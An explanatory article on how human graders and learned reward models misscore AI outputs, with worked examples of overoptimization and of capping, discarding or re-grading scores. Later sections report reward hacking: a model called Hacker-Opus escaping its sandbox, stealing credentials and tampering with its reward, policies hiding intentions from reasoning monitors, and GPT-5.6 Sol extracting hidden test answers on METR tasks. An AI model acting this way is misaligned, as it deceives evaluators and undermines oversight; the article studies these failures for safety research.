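# Correcting and overriding the scores of human graders and learned evaluators

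## How outputs are scored, and how scores go wrong

Developers use scores to train and test AI systems. A grader looks at something the system has produced, such as an answer to a question or a piece of code, and gives it a number or a verdict, which then helps determine how the system changes. Some graders are people. Others are learned evaluators, which are models that have learned to grade from examples or from human judgments. Developers rely on them because a training run needs far more grades than people could supply. Both kinds of grader sometimes score an output far too high or far too low. The overseer, who is the person, team or other system with authority over how the scores count, must then either let the mistaken score stand or override it by deciding that it won't count as given.

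Researchers call the model in training the policy, a term from reinforcement learning for a rule for choosing actions. A language model's actions are its outputs. An output's true quality is how good it is by the standard that the developers meant the score to measure. Nobody observes true quality directly, so developers need graders, and the graders' mistakes are hard to see.

### What human graders do

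Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's judgments. Graders may rate a single answer, say from 1 to 5, or pick the better of two answers to the same prompt. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) reports that common practice is to train on comparisons. A typical comparison scale has five steps, from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, used eight steps in early work. An even number of steps has no midpoint, so its graders could not declare a tie. The developers then kept only which answer won, so the training data did not show how strongly the graders preferred it.

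Comparison is appealing because telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. But the winner of a comparison can still be wrong, because when both answers are false, the less false one is recorded in the data as "chosen".

Graders also have habits that aren't in their instructions. Lambert lists preferences for long answers, certain formatting and answers that flatter the user, and a tendency to judge an answer by its opening. The preferences for length and formatting are easier to detect and correct than the others. Human grading is also expensive. A contract worth about $500,000, with deliveries over six weeks, is considered small.

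### From comparisons to a reward model

To get more grades than they can buy, developers train a reward model, a learned evaluator that takes a prompt and an output and returns one number. The graders supplied only winners, so something has to turn winners into numbers. The usual device is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Suppose that each answer has a hidden score r. The probability that a grader prefers answer A to answer B is then

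P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the probability climbs towards 1 as A's lead grows.

A half-trained reward model might score output A at 1.2 and output B at 0.4. From A's lead of 0.8, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that a human grader will pick A with probability 0.69. If the grader does pick A, the training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that choice, −ln 0.69 = 0.37. Training then raises A's score and lowers B's in proportion to 0.31, the probability the model gave to the other choice. If the grader picks B, the loss is 1.17, and training moves the scores the other way in proportion to 0.69. Over many thousands of pairs, these adjustments produce scores that reproduce the graders' choices about as well as the model can. If 70 graders in 100 prefer A, the best-fitting lead is ln(0.7/0.3),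 or about 0.85.

The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Adding 10 to both changes no prediction, so a reward of 3 means nothing by itself, and a 3 on one prompt need not mean the same as a 3 on another. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, describes the fitting as logistic regression on score differences. It cautions that using the formula does not imply that human values are a single number, and that the data do not fully determine the scores outside the range of the comparisons. If every losing answer was obviously bad, the reward model may learn coarse qualities such as format and miss subtle ones such as truthfulness. *Lecture 8*, which accompanies Lambert's book, points out that the classical theorem behind a single utility number, which von Neumann and Morgenstern proved in 1947, holds only for preferences that obey certain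 axioms, including transitivity. Graders' preferences drift, depend on framing and can be circular.

### LLM judges and verifiers

An LLM judge is a large language model with instructions to grade. Like a person, it can label pairs for a reward model, or its scores can serve directly as rewards, as *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) explains. Many developers give the judge a rubric, a list of explicit criteria. The judge marks each criterion, and a formula combines the marks into one score. This extends scoring to tasks with no single right answer, but according to *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), it depends strongly on the quality of the checker. The experiments in *Judging the Judges* (2026) support this, since the choice of judge made a meaningful difference to the trained policy even when the rubric was fixed.

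A judge that only reads an answer may also fail to determine whether it meets a mechanical constraint, such as one checked by counting, even when the rubric states the constraint correctly. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) therefore proposes a judge with tools.

Such constraints are the natural ground of verifiers, programs or models that return pass or fail. One of Lambert's examples is a request for a short poem about a goldfish in which each sentence starts with the letter g. A few lines of code settle whether a poem complies. Unit tests do the same for software and known solutions for mathematics, and where the wording of an answer varies, a model can compare it with a reference. Verifiers are narrow, though. A check on the final answer, as Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, point out, ignores the steps that led there,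 so a lucky guess with invented reasoning passes as easily as a sound derivation. (A dreadful poem about a goldfish passes too.)

### What a score does

In reinforcement learning, the policy produces outputs, an evaluator scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A raw score has no fixed zero, so the update needs a baseline, which can come from the scores of a group of outputs for the same prompt. The score minus the baseline is called the advantage. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) uses a common version in which the baseline is the average score of the other outputs in the group. GRPO, another common method, subtracts the average of the whole group and usually divides by the spread of the scores.

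Suppose four answers score 2, 1, 1 and 0. By the first formula, their advantages are 1.33, 0, 0 and −1.33, so training makes the first answer more likely and the last less likely, and leaves the middle two alone. If the evaluator mistakenly gives the last answer 6 instead of 0, its advantage rises to 4.67 and the others fall to −0.67, −2 and −2. Training then makes the best answer less likely, even though its own score was correct.

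Training often includes a brake. Developers keep a frozen copy of the starting model, the reference, and charge the policy for drifting away from it. The goal becomes

average score − β × KL(policy ‖ reference)

where β sets the strength of the brake. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence: take the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability for an output and the reference's probability for it, and average over the policy's outputs. An answer that has become ten times as likely contributes ln 10, about 2.3, and at β = 0.1 costs 0.23 points. The brake makes sense because a reward model usually learned from outputs not too different from the starting model's, and its scores deserve less trust further out.

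The penalty for drifting from the reference policy limits the damage from a bad score but doesn't remove it. With this penalty, the best possible policy's odds of one output against another are the reference's odds times e^(score difference/β), where β is the penalty's strength. An output with one undeserved point therefore ends up e^(1/β) times too likely relative to a correctly scored rival, which is about 2.7 times at β = 1 and 22,000 times at β = 0.1. The penalty also applies to good changes from the reference as well as bad ones.

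In best-of-n selection, the policy produces n outputs, the evaluator scores them all, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. The selection itself doesn't change the policy. Developers can use it to choose what a user sees, or they can train on the selected outputs, a practice called rejection sampling, which Lambert describes as one of the most widely used and least documented methods in preference fine-tuning. Because the system keeps only the highest-scoring of, say, sixteen outputs, it can select a bad one that was scored too high even if the other fifteen scores are accurate. A good output that was scored too low may be discarded.

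### What counts as a misjudgment

A misjudgment is a gap between an output's score and its true quality. Put both on a common scale and subtract true quality from the score: a positive result is over-scoring, a negative one under-scoring. (Wang and colleagues subtract the other way round, so over-scoring comes out negative in what they call the proxy gap.)

*Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the true quality of each answer is obvious. The prompt asks for the name of a 2019 Wimbledon winner, and a reward model called Skywork V1 scores the candidate answers.

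| Answer | Correct? | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Novak Djokovic | yes | −1.3 |
| Barbora Strýcová | yes | −1.7 |
| Hsieh Su-wei | yes | −8.2 |
| Juan Sebastián Cabal | yes | −15.4 |
| Jack Sock | no | −18.8 |
| Robert Farah | yes | −19.3 |
| Martina Hingis | no | −21.9 |

Sock, a wrong answer, scores half a point higher than Farah, a correct one. Only differences between scores carry meaning, so this pair alone can't show whether Sock is scored too high or Farah too low. The rest of the table shows that the larger error is that Farah is scored too low. Farah is 18 points below Djokovic, which is equally correct, while Sock is only 3 points above Hingis, which is equally wrong.

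The best reward models agree with annotated human preferences 94% of the time on the benchmark RewardBench and 84% on its successor. But such benchmarks mostly assume that one answer is better than the others, as Viswanathan and colleagues observe, so spurious differences between the scores of equally good answers barely affect the results.

Errors can also be random or systematic. A tired grader who clicks the wrong button makes a random error, unrelated to the output. Averaging 25 independent grades reduces the typical size of such errors to a fifth. Systematic error is correlated with some feature of the output, such as its length, and averaging doesn't reduce it. Training widens the difference, because a policy can learn to produce that feature. Viswanathan and colleagues stress that the spurious part of a reward model's score may look like noise across a sample of answers but still be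 a fixed function of the answer, which a policy can learn.

Random error also does some harm. Huang and colleagues note that when the answers in a group are about equally good, noise can exceed the real differences between them, and training then strengthens some answers and weakens others arbitrarily. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* argues that post-training is robust to erroneous rewards, and this is still much more plausible for random errors than for systematic ones.

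Training makes over-scored outputs more common, so the error spreads. In bad cases, the score keeps rising while true quality falls, which researchers call over-optimization. Training also makes under-scored outputs rarer, which leaves less evidence of the mistake. For a pass-or-fail judge, the corresponding errors are false positives (bad outputs that pass) and false negatives (good outputs that fail).

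A surprising score isn't always wrong. One grader may prefer "Simona Halep" as the answer to the Wimbledon question because she follows women's tennis, while a colleague may prefer "Novak Djokovic", and neither has made a mistake. Viswanathan and colleagues' term "rating indeterminacy" covers preferences like these, which come from personal context or subjective reading and not from a difference in quality. The Bradley–Terry formula doesn't distinguish such preferences from mistakes. A split of 70 to 30 gives a lead of 0.85 whether the 30 overlooked a factual error or simply like shorter summaries. An even split gives a lead of zero whether the graders have strong opposing preferences or are generally indifferent.

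A rough test for telling a grading error from a difference in taste is whether the graders would still disagree if they all saw the same evidence. A grader who missed a bug will usually change the grade when someone points it out, but one who likes short summaries will still prefer them. An overseer who overrides a matter of taste only replaces one preference with another. In practice, errors and taste are hard to tell apart, and competent auditors disagree about which is which.

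### The reward model that favoured apologies

Huang and colleagues describe a clear case of scores going wrong. During its training, a reward model came to give high scores to responses that contained apologies. When reinforcement learning began, the policy apologized persistently and received inflated rewards, and the training run collapsed. The bias may plausibly have come from comparison data in which the more courteous of two answers tended to win, perhaps for reasons other than courtesy. This is a single case study, so it cannot show how often such failures happen.

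This was systematic over-scoring, since the extra points went with a feature that a policy can easily add to any answer. Taste doesn't explain it, because no competent grader thinks that an apology improves a correct sum. The way advantages are calculated shows how the policy could pick up the habit. In a group of four equally good answers, an apology worth three undeserved points gives its answer an advantage of 3 and each of the others −1. Some rounds later, all four answers apologize, so the bonus cancels out and every advantage returns to zero. The scores still don't push the policy back, because an answer without an apology would score three points below the rest. The average score has risen by three, which looks like progress on a chart of the training run.

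Anyone who read the outputs would notice the apologies, but nobody can read every output of a training run. An overseer therefore needs a way to spot bad scores from the part they can see. They could then lower a bad score, limit how much any score can count, throw the answer out or send it to another grader. Each of these would change the advantages of the whole group differently. Someone must also have the authority to decide, and it is not obvious who, because an overseer can be wrong too.

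## When a high score is a sign of error

An overseer who can read only a few hundred outputs from a training run should probably start with those that scored highest. Most of these scored so highly partly because they are good and partly because the evaluator erred in their favour. Their scores are therefore too high on average, even if the evaluator is right on average across all outputs.

### How much of a high score to believe

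Treat a score as true quality plus an error. Suppose that the errors average zero and have nothing to do with quality, and that quality and error both follow bell curves (normal distributions). Then

expected quality = mean + share × (score − mean)

share = variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so the share is the part of the scores' variance that comes from real differences in quality. If quality and error follow bell curves, the best prediction of quality from a score is a straight line through the mean, and its slope is the covariance of quality and score divided by the variance of the score. Because error is unrelated to quality, that covariance equals the variance of quality, and the variance of the score is the sum of the variances of quality and error, so the slope equals the share. Gao, Schulman and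 Hilton (2022) prove the formula in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* and show that it also holds approximately for errors of other shapes if they are small.

If quality and error have equal variances, the share is one half. A score 4 points above the mean then implies a quality 2 points above it, and the other 2 points are expected error. If the error variance is a quarter of the quality variance, the same score implies a quality 3.2 points above the mean, and if the error variance is three times the quality variance, it implies a quality 1 point above. The formula also applies to scores below the mean, so with equal variances, an output that scored 4 points below the mean is probably only 2 points below it in quality.

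These are averages, and single outputs vary around them. If both variances are 4, about one in thirteen of the outputs that score 4 points above the mean deserve all 4 points or more. Shrinking every score by the same share doesn't change the ranking, so the top-scoring output still has the highest expected quality. Gao and colleagues conclude that if this were the only kind of error, true quality would always rise with the score, only more slowly.

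The overstatement grows when the top-scoring output is selected from a larger set. If quality and error each have a standard deviation of 1, the best of 16 outputs scores about 2.5 above the mean, and 1.25 of that is error. The best of 1,000 scores about 4.6 above the mean, and 2.3 of that is error. The larger search finds a better output, but that output's score overstates its quality by more.

### When large errors are not rare enough

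The formula depends on very large errors being very rare. Suppose an evaluator scores 999 outputs in 1,000 exactly right. Its error on the remaining one comes from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, while quality still has a standard deviation of 1.

| Score above the mean | Expected quality with ordinary errors (standard deviation 1) | Expected quality with rare large errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
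| 2 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 2.97 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 3.15 |
| 5 | 2.50 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 0.10 |

The evaluator with rare large errors is much better than the other up to a score of 4, but nearly useless at 5. Only one output in 3.5 million is at least 5 points better than average, but about one in 3,200 receives an undeserved bonus of 5 points or more, so almost every score of 5 is a mistake. Someone who knew only the variances would miss this, because the rare errors have an overall variance of just 0.1, and the shrinkage formula would put the expected quality of an output scored 5 at 4.5.

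*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves general results about this contrast. Errors are heavy-tailed if the chance of an error larger than x shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve as x grows, as 1/x³ does. Otherwise they are light-tailed. The rare errors in the table are light-tailed by this definition, though over the range shown they act much like a heavy tail. Suppose error and quality are independent, and an overseer keeps only outputs that score above some threshold. If the tails are light enough and quality has no upper limit, the expected quality of the remaining outputs grows without bound as the threshold rises. If errors are heavy-tailed and quality has a lighter tail, expected quality instead falls back to the average of all outputs.

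The KL penalty, which lowers the policy's reward as it drifts from the reference, doesn't solve the problem in the heavy-tailed case. Suppose the chance of a score above t is 1/t³. A policy can raise its average score by more than a point if it produces outputs above t with probability 1/t and otherwise behaves as before. The resulting KL divergence is 0.37 at t = 10 and only 0.013 at t = 1,000, because the policy has changed just one output in a thousand. If the extra score is all error, the average true quality barely moves. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. They prove that such policies exist, which doesn't mean that training will find them. Bounding the score rules out this failure, which is one argument for caps.

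Kwa and colleagues tested whether the errors of real reward models are heavy-tailed, using two open models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one, Starling, with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 strings of random tokens with each model and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The scores looked light-tailed, except that Starling's scores on random strings were ambiguous. They then searched directly for strings that Starling scored highly. The best one they found was so improbable that a policy producing it 1% of the time would incur a KL divergence of 13.35, for a gain of only two or three hundredths of a point.

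This is reassuring about those two models but isn't conclusive. The tests measured the tails of scores, while the theorems concern the tails of errors, which nobody can measure without knowing true quality. The search also covered only a tiny fraction of the more than 10^2000 possible strings. Finally, the favorable result for light tails assumes independence, and Kwa and colleagues concede that real reward models seem to violate this assumption.

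Their counterexample shows how much it matters that an evaluator's error is independent of quality. In it, quality has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The evaluator scores outputs exactly when they are more than one point from the average, and adds a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2 to the rest. Its scores are right on average at every level of quality, and its errors have light tails. Yet nearly every score above 4 belongs to a middling output, because a middling output with a large positive error is far more common than an output that is really 4 points better than average. The expected quality of outputs that score above the overseer's threshold stays near 1 or below, however high the threshold is.

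### The turning point

In a 2022 study at OpenAI, Gao and colleagues had already seen quality fall as scores rose. They needed a measure of true quality at every stage of optimization, and human labels would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller proxy reward models, ranging from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's comparisons of 100,000 pairs of answers. Then they optimized a policy against a proxy and tracked the scores from both the proxy and the gold model.

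They measured how far optimization had gone by d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting one. For best-of-n selection the divergence depends only on n: it is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for n = 1,000. The gold scores followed two curves:

best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × ln d)

The starting policy's average score is set to zero. The coefficient α describes how fast the gold score improves with d, and β describes how fast further optimization reduces that improvement. Both coefficients depend on the method, the proxy's size, and the proxy's training data.

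The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β, at a height of α²/4β, and is back at zero by d = α/β. Take α = 1 and β = 0.25 for illustration. The peak comes at d = 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 answers, and the gold score there is 1. At d = 3, or about 22,000 answers, the gold score is 0.75. The overseer has paid for 150 times as many answers and got a worse one. For reinforcement learning, the peak comes where ln d = α/β − 1. (That formula has an infinite slope at the origin, so it can't hold for very small d.)

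Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve from data up to n = 1,000, and the curve then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they could be optimized further before the gold score fell. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. The gold score peaked at almost the same divergence for a policy with 6 billion parameters as for one with 1.2 billion, though two sizes are few to generalize from. The KL penalty worked like stopping early and didn't improve the gold score at a given divergence. Gao and colleagues suspect that this result is sensitive to their training settings.

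Shrinkage can't explain the downturn, because under the shrinkage formula quality never falls as the score rises. Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to outputs unlike any in the proxy's training data. If the longer answer was always better in the training comparisons, the proxy may keep giving higher scores to longer answers far beyond the point where length helps. Kwa and colleagues offer the compatible explanation that the features that produce large errors also lower quality, so error and quality aren't independent. But they allow that OpenAI's reward models may simply have had heavier tails than the ones they tested.

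### What later work changes

Errors at the top of the ranking also do the most damage. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) analyse a policy at the optimum under a KL penalty, where an output's weight grows exponentially with its score. If scores run from 0 to 1, spread evenly under the starting model, and the penalty's strength β is 0.1 (unrelated to the β in Gao's curves), the outputs that formed the top-scoring tenth make up 63% of what the trained policy produces. Zhang and colleagues calculate that when an evaluator ranks the best outputs in reverse order, performance looks acceptable while the policy stays close to the starting model but collapses as it moves away. An evaluator that ranks only the best 10% correctly and misgrades everything else soon comes close to ideal performance.

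The researchers tested the idea by refining rubrics until the rubrics could separate very good answers from one another. On a set of general prompts, the trained model's win rate against a stronger related model rose from 31.3% with the first rubrics to 39.7% with the refined ones. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the comparisons, so some of the gain may reflect its biases.

Gao's curves left a practical question open, namely how far developers should optimize when they have collected a given number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, answer it with a bound:

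gain in true quality ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the standard deviation of true quality, K is the maximum KL divergence allowed between the policy and the reference, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the fraction of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The K part holds because a policy that stays close to the reference can favour good outputs only to a limited degree. The M part holds because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses. At best, they reveal which of the 2pM relevant responses is the best, and the expected maximum of N draws from a normal distribution grows roughly as √(2 ln N).

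K should therefore grow in proportion to ln(pM). A smaller budget misses some of the possible improvement, and a larger one risks over-optimization. If p is 1, increasing the data 500-fold, from 600 comparisons to 300,000, only about doubles the budget that the data can support and raises the bound on the gain by about 40%.

Aouad and colleagues' proof connects these laws with shrinkage by constructing a proxy that scores each response at its expected quality given all the comparisons. Under any policy, this proxy's average score equals the average true quality, so optimizing harder against it may stop helping but doesn't lower true quality. The turning point in Gao's experiments is therefore a fault of the proxies people fit, not an unavoidable result of too little data.

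In the experiments, a gold model with 70 billion parameters labelled the pairs, and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters learned from them. The square root of ln M fitted the best achievable gain closely. For the smallest proxy, plain ln M fitted about as well, and slightly better with noisy labels, so the exact form is less certain than the finding that the gain grows slowly. Aouad and colleagues did not test human preferences or train a policy; they picked or reweighted outputs from a fixed model. The law describes how the budget should grow but not how large it should be, because the constants and p are unknown for any real dataset.

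### What can follow when wrong scores stand

The losses described so far are in the quality of work on the task, but a policy may also learn something more general from undeserved rewards. Reward hacking is earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*, published in August 2026, describes what happened when Anthropic allowed reward hacking on a large scale. Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 of the company's own training environments, all of which they knew were open to cheating. They regard this as a plausible stand-in for a real training run at a company that had made no serious effort to prevent or detect such cheating.

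The model, named Hacker-Opus, learned to cheat in training, and its misconduct spread well beyond that. In simulated cybersecurity tests, it broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked outside infrastructure to get an answer key, even after describing the target as real. The checkpoint it was trained from never made an unauthorized attack in the same tests. Hacker-Opus was also willing to tamper with its own reward function, and it gave advice on building bioweapons when that would satisfy a grader.

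Hacker-Opus appeared aligned when no grader was visible and no misconduct would earn a high reward. Qi and colleagues found no sign that it tried to preserve itself, sabotaged research, or sought reward beyond the current task. The damage is therefore narrower but also harder to find, and they report that ordinary behavioural evaluations scarcely reveal it. The blog Astral Codex Ten describes this narrowness as potentially very good news, because training on graded tasks would then leave a model's conduct elsewhere intact. That seems too optimistic for agents whose ordinary work includes tests and success criteria, though it is unclear how much of that work a model treats as graded.

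The comparison with the starting checkpoint is good evidence that this training caused the attacks, but weaker evidence about other training runs. Qi and colleagues chose the environments for their flaws, and they call reward hacking only a plausible risk factor behind recent real incidents. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* presents a contrary case, in which a model learned to cheat without the severe consequences. Undeserved rewards can therefore lead to serious misconduct, but nobody has shown how often they do.

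### Warning signs

The easiest sign to check is whether a score is near the top of the distribution. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes a case in which a reward model placed an answer to a mathematics problem at the 99.8th percentile of all scored responses. The answer was long and laid out its reasoning step by step, but it ignored the required format and was wrong. A second model, trained to recognize familiar kinds of response, flagged it as unlike the good answers in the training data. Neither sign proves an error, though. In any batch of 8,192 responses, about 16 lie above the 99.8th percentile, however good or bad the batch is, and an answer may be unfamiliar because it is better than anything in the training data.

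A score that keeps rising while an independent measure stalls is stronger evidence of error than a high score alone. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends comparing the final system against human judgments kept out of training, and also testing it with adversarial prompts and calibration checks. The comparison fails if the independent judges share the evaluator's weaknesses. If both favor long answers, for example, both measures rise and the overseer sees no gap.

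Repetition was the sign of error in the policy that apologized in every answer. Huang and colleagues found that the same failure also shows in a policy's hidden states, the numbers it computes while processing a text. These differed clearly between over-optimized and normal responses, on average over several groups with eight of each. But the hidden states for the same response also change during training, so a detector set up early in a run may later give false alarms. Repetition may also be harmless, since a policy that has learned a required format will use it every time.

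Developers can also track the KL divergence from the reference policy, which takes little compute. The survey by Wang and colleagues lists it as a way to catch large overall shifts. Gao and colleagues warn against inferring much more from it, because a policy can move far from the reference in ways that affect neither score nor quality, while a small, targeted change can alter its behaviour drastically. Stress tests vary an answer's formatting or length to see whether the score changes, but they find only the weaknesses that someone thought to test for. Disagreement among evaluators is another signal of error, though evaluators with similar training may all make the same mistake.

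An overseer can look for signs of cheating in a policy's written reasoning. Hacker-Opus's reasoning, for example, showed a strong desire to satisfy the grader. But Wang and colleagues report that reasoning models often don't mention hints they have used, and that a policy trained against a monitor of its reasoning can learn to hide its intentions while continuing to cheat.

A suspicious score may be right. Gao and colleagues list the answers that best-of-n selection chose, as n increased, for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

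| n | Selected answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | a sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | a tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | a bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | a pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

An overseer who distrusted every proxy score above 0.8 would have been right about the tornado but, going by the gold model's scores, wrong about the pothole. Both models scored the pothole highest, although most people would say the answer is a sponge.

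## What it means to adjust, cap, discard or replace a score

An overseer who decides that a score is wrong can correct it in several ways, and these can push training in opposite directions. An adjustment computes a new score from the old one, and caps and discounts are two kinds. A cap lowers every score above an upper limit to that limit, or raises every score below a lower limit to that limit. A discount lowers a score further the more the overseer doubts it. Discarding a score removes both it and the output from the data, so training neither rewards nor penalizes the output. Re-grading replaces the score with one from another judge, so the old score has no influence.

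### Four answers and one bad score

Suppose a policy writes four answers to the same prompt, and the evaluator scores A at 1.0, B at 1.4, C at 1.8 and D at 6.0. Careful review confirms the first three scores but puts D at 0.2, so C is the best answer and D the worst. The training method is GRPO, so each answer's advantage is its score minus the group mean, divided by the group's population standard deviation. With the scores as given, the mean is 2.55 and the standard deviation is 2.012. D's advantage is 3.45/2.012 = +1.71 and C's is −0.75/2.012 = −0.37, so training makes the worst answer more likely and the best one less likely.

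The table gives the advantages after each correction to D. The discount of one half and the cap of 2.0 are only illustrations.

| Treatment of D | D counts as | A | B | C | D | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Left alone | 6.0 | −0.77 | −0.57 | −0.37 | +1.71 | 2.55 |
| Discounted by half | 3.0 | −1.07 | −0.53 | 0.00 | +1.60 | 1.80 |
| Capped at 2.0 | 2.0 | −1.43 | −0.39 | +0.65 | +1.17 | 1.55 |
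| Discarded | – | −1.22 | 0.00 | +1.22 | – | 1.40 |
| Re-graded | 0.2 | −0.17 | +0.51 | +1.18 | −1.52 | 1.10 |

The discount takes three points off D's score but hardly changes its advantage, because the standard deviation shrinks too. In a group of four, no advantage can exceed √3, or about 1.73. D's advantage depends mostly on whether D still has the highest score. At a score of 6.0 it is already close to the limit, and a score of 600 would barely raise it.

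With the cap, C now gets a push in the right direction, but D gets a larger one. Lowering the cap to 1.8 would make C and D equal, and lowering it further would erase the difference between C and B. No cap would put D below either of them, so a cap can limit the reward for a bad answer but can't turn it into a penalty.

Discarding D and re-grading it have almost the same effect on C but different effects on D. If D scored highly because it contained an apology, for example, re-grading trains the policy against the apology, while discarding leaves the habit roughly as common as it was. Discarding also moves the largest negative push to A, which is a better answer than D but is now the worst one left.

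Developers have to discard D's score before calculating the mean. If they left the 6.0 in the group and only skipped the update for D, C, the best answer, would still have an advantage of −0.37, so training would still discourage it.

All this assumes that the review of D was right. If D really deserved its 6.0, its proper advantage was +1.71, and the re-grade gives the best answer by far a push of −1.52. Discarding it would waste a good example, and capping it would cost only about a third of its advantage. So the correction that does the most good when the overseer is right also does the most harm when the overseer is wrong. An overseer who is confident about D should re-grade it, and one who merely distrusts a 6.0 has some reason to prefer a milder correction. (Who may make that decision is a separate matter.)

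### One score, every score or a whole source

Re-grading D corrects only that score, and the overseer must have looked at D to do it. The next answer with the same fault is still scored wrongly. A rule, such as a cap or a deduction of three points for every needless apology, also applies to outputs that nobody has read. This makes it useful but also risky, because a cap of 2.0 also lowers a deserved 6.0.

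Some correction rules have no effect on this kind of training. If developers halve every score in the group, the distances from the mean and the standard deviation both halve, so every advantage stays the same. Subtracting a point from every score, or shrinking all scores by the same share to estimate true quality, also leaves the advantages unchanged. A rule can change the advantages only if it treats some scores differently from others, which is why the choice of limit matters so much for caps.

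Overseers can also change how much a whole source of scores counts. Suppose a second evaluator agrees with the first about A, B and C but gives D 0.2, and the final score is a weighted average of the two evaluators' scores. With equal weights, D gets 3.1 and still comes first. C overtakes D only when the first evaluator's weight falls below about 28%. But the new weight applies to everything the two evaluators score, including outputs on which the first is right and the second wrong. One bad score is poor evidence for a change that large, so an overseer would want to know how often each evaluator errs and on what kinds of output. The same goes for dropping all of one human grader's comparisons, which amounts to giving that grader a weight of zero.

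These corrections also affect measurement. If the four answers came from a test instead of a training run, the result might be the average score in the last column of the table. The true average is 1.10, and only the re-grade recovers it. Discarding D gives 1.40, because it removes a bad answer along with its inaccurate score. Although discarding was a fairly cautious choice in training, in a test it makes the model look better than it is.

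### Three time horizons for one model

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, faced this choice in June 2026 when it set out to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a paper by METR researchers, introduced this measure. It is the length of task at which the model is as likely to succeed as to fail, where length means how long a human expert needs, not how long the model works.

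METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. The model attempts each of more than a hundred tasks six times. Most of them come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the result. METR then fits a logistic curve, which, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* notes, predicts success from the logarithm of the human time. It can be written as

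P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the horizon and b describes how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is one half.

The program that checks the result can pass a run that it shouldn't. In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) counts a run as cheating if the model improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using strategies that the task disallows. In one task, Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Language models, keyword searches and people flag suspicious runs, and several human reviewers then decide the scores. METR has a rule for scoring cheating runs, but people decide case by case which runs count as cheating.

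METR detected cheating at a higher rate in Sol than in any other public model it had tested on the same software, so the rule mattered more than usual.

| Cheating runs count as | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Nothing (discarded) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | over 270 hours | – |

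Counting a cheating run as a success keeps the checking program's score, while counting it as a failure changes the score to zero. A cap would have no effect because no run can score higher than a pass.

### Why discarding lost so much

An invented example shows how one set of runs can give such different horizons. Suppose a model makes 100 runs on two-hour tasks and succeeds honestly in 90. It also makes 100 runs on sixteen-hour tasks, with 25 honest successes, 25 honest failures and 50 runs in which it cheats and passes. Counting the cheating runs as failures gives a success rate of 25% on the long tasks, and the fitted curve puts the horizon at 8 hours. Discarding them gives 50% and 16 hours, and counting them as successes gives 75% and 128 hours.

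The last figure, 128 hours, is eight times the length of the longest task in the example. The success rate falls only from 90% to 75% between two-hour and sixteen-hour tasks, so the curve has to continue that gentle decline far beyond the tested lengths to reach 50%. A small change in the number of passes on the longest tasks can therefore move the horizon a great deal.

Now suppose that the model cheated in all 100 of the sixteen-hour runs. If the overseer counts these runs as failures, the horizon lies between two and sixteen hours. If the overseer discards them, only the two-hour tasks are left. The model nearly always completes those, so they show that its horizon is longer than two hours, but not how much longer. The most informative tasks are the ones the model sometimes fails.

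METR reports that discarding Sol's cheating attempts left no data for several informative long tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR's data had only 14 tasks in the range of one to four hours, where the leading models of 2025 had their time horizons. METR has since enlarged the set, but losing even a few of the longest tasks still removes much of the evidence about where a strong model begins to fail.

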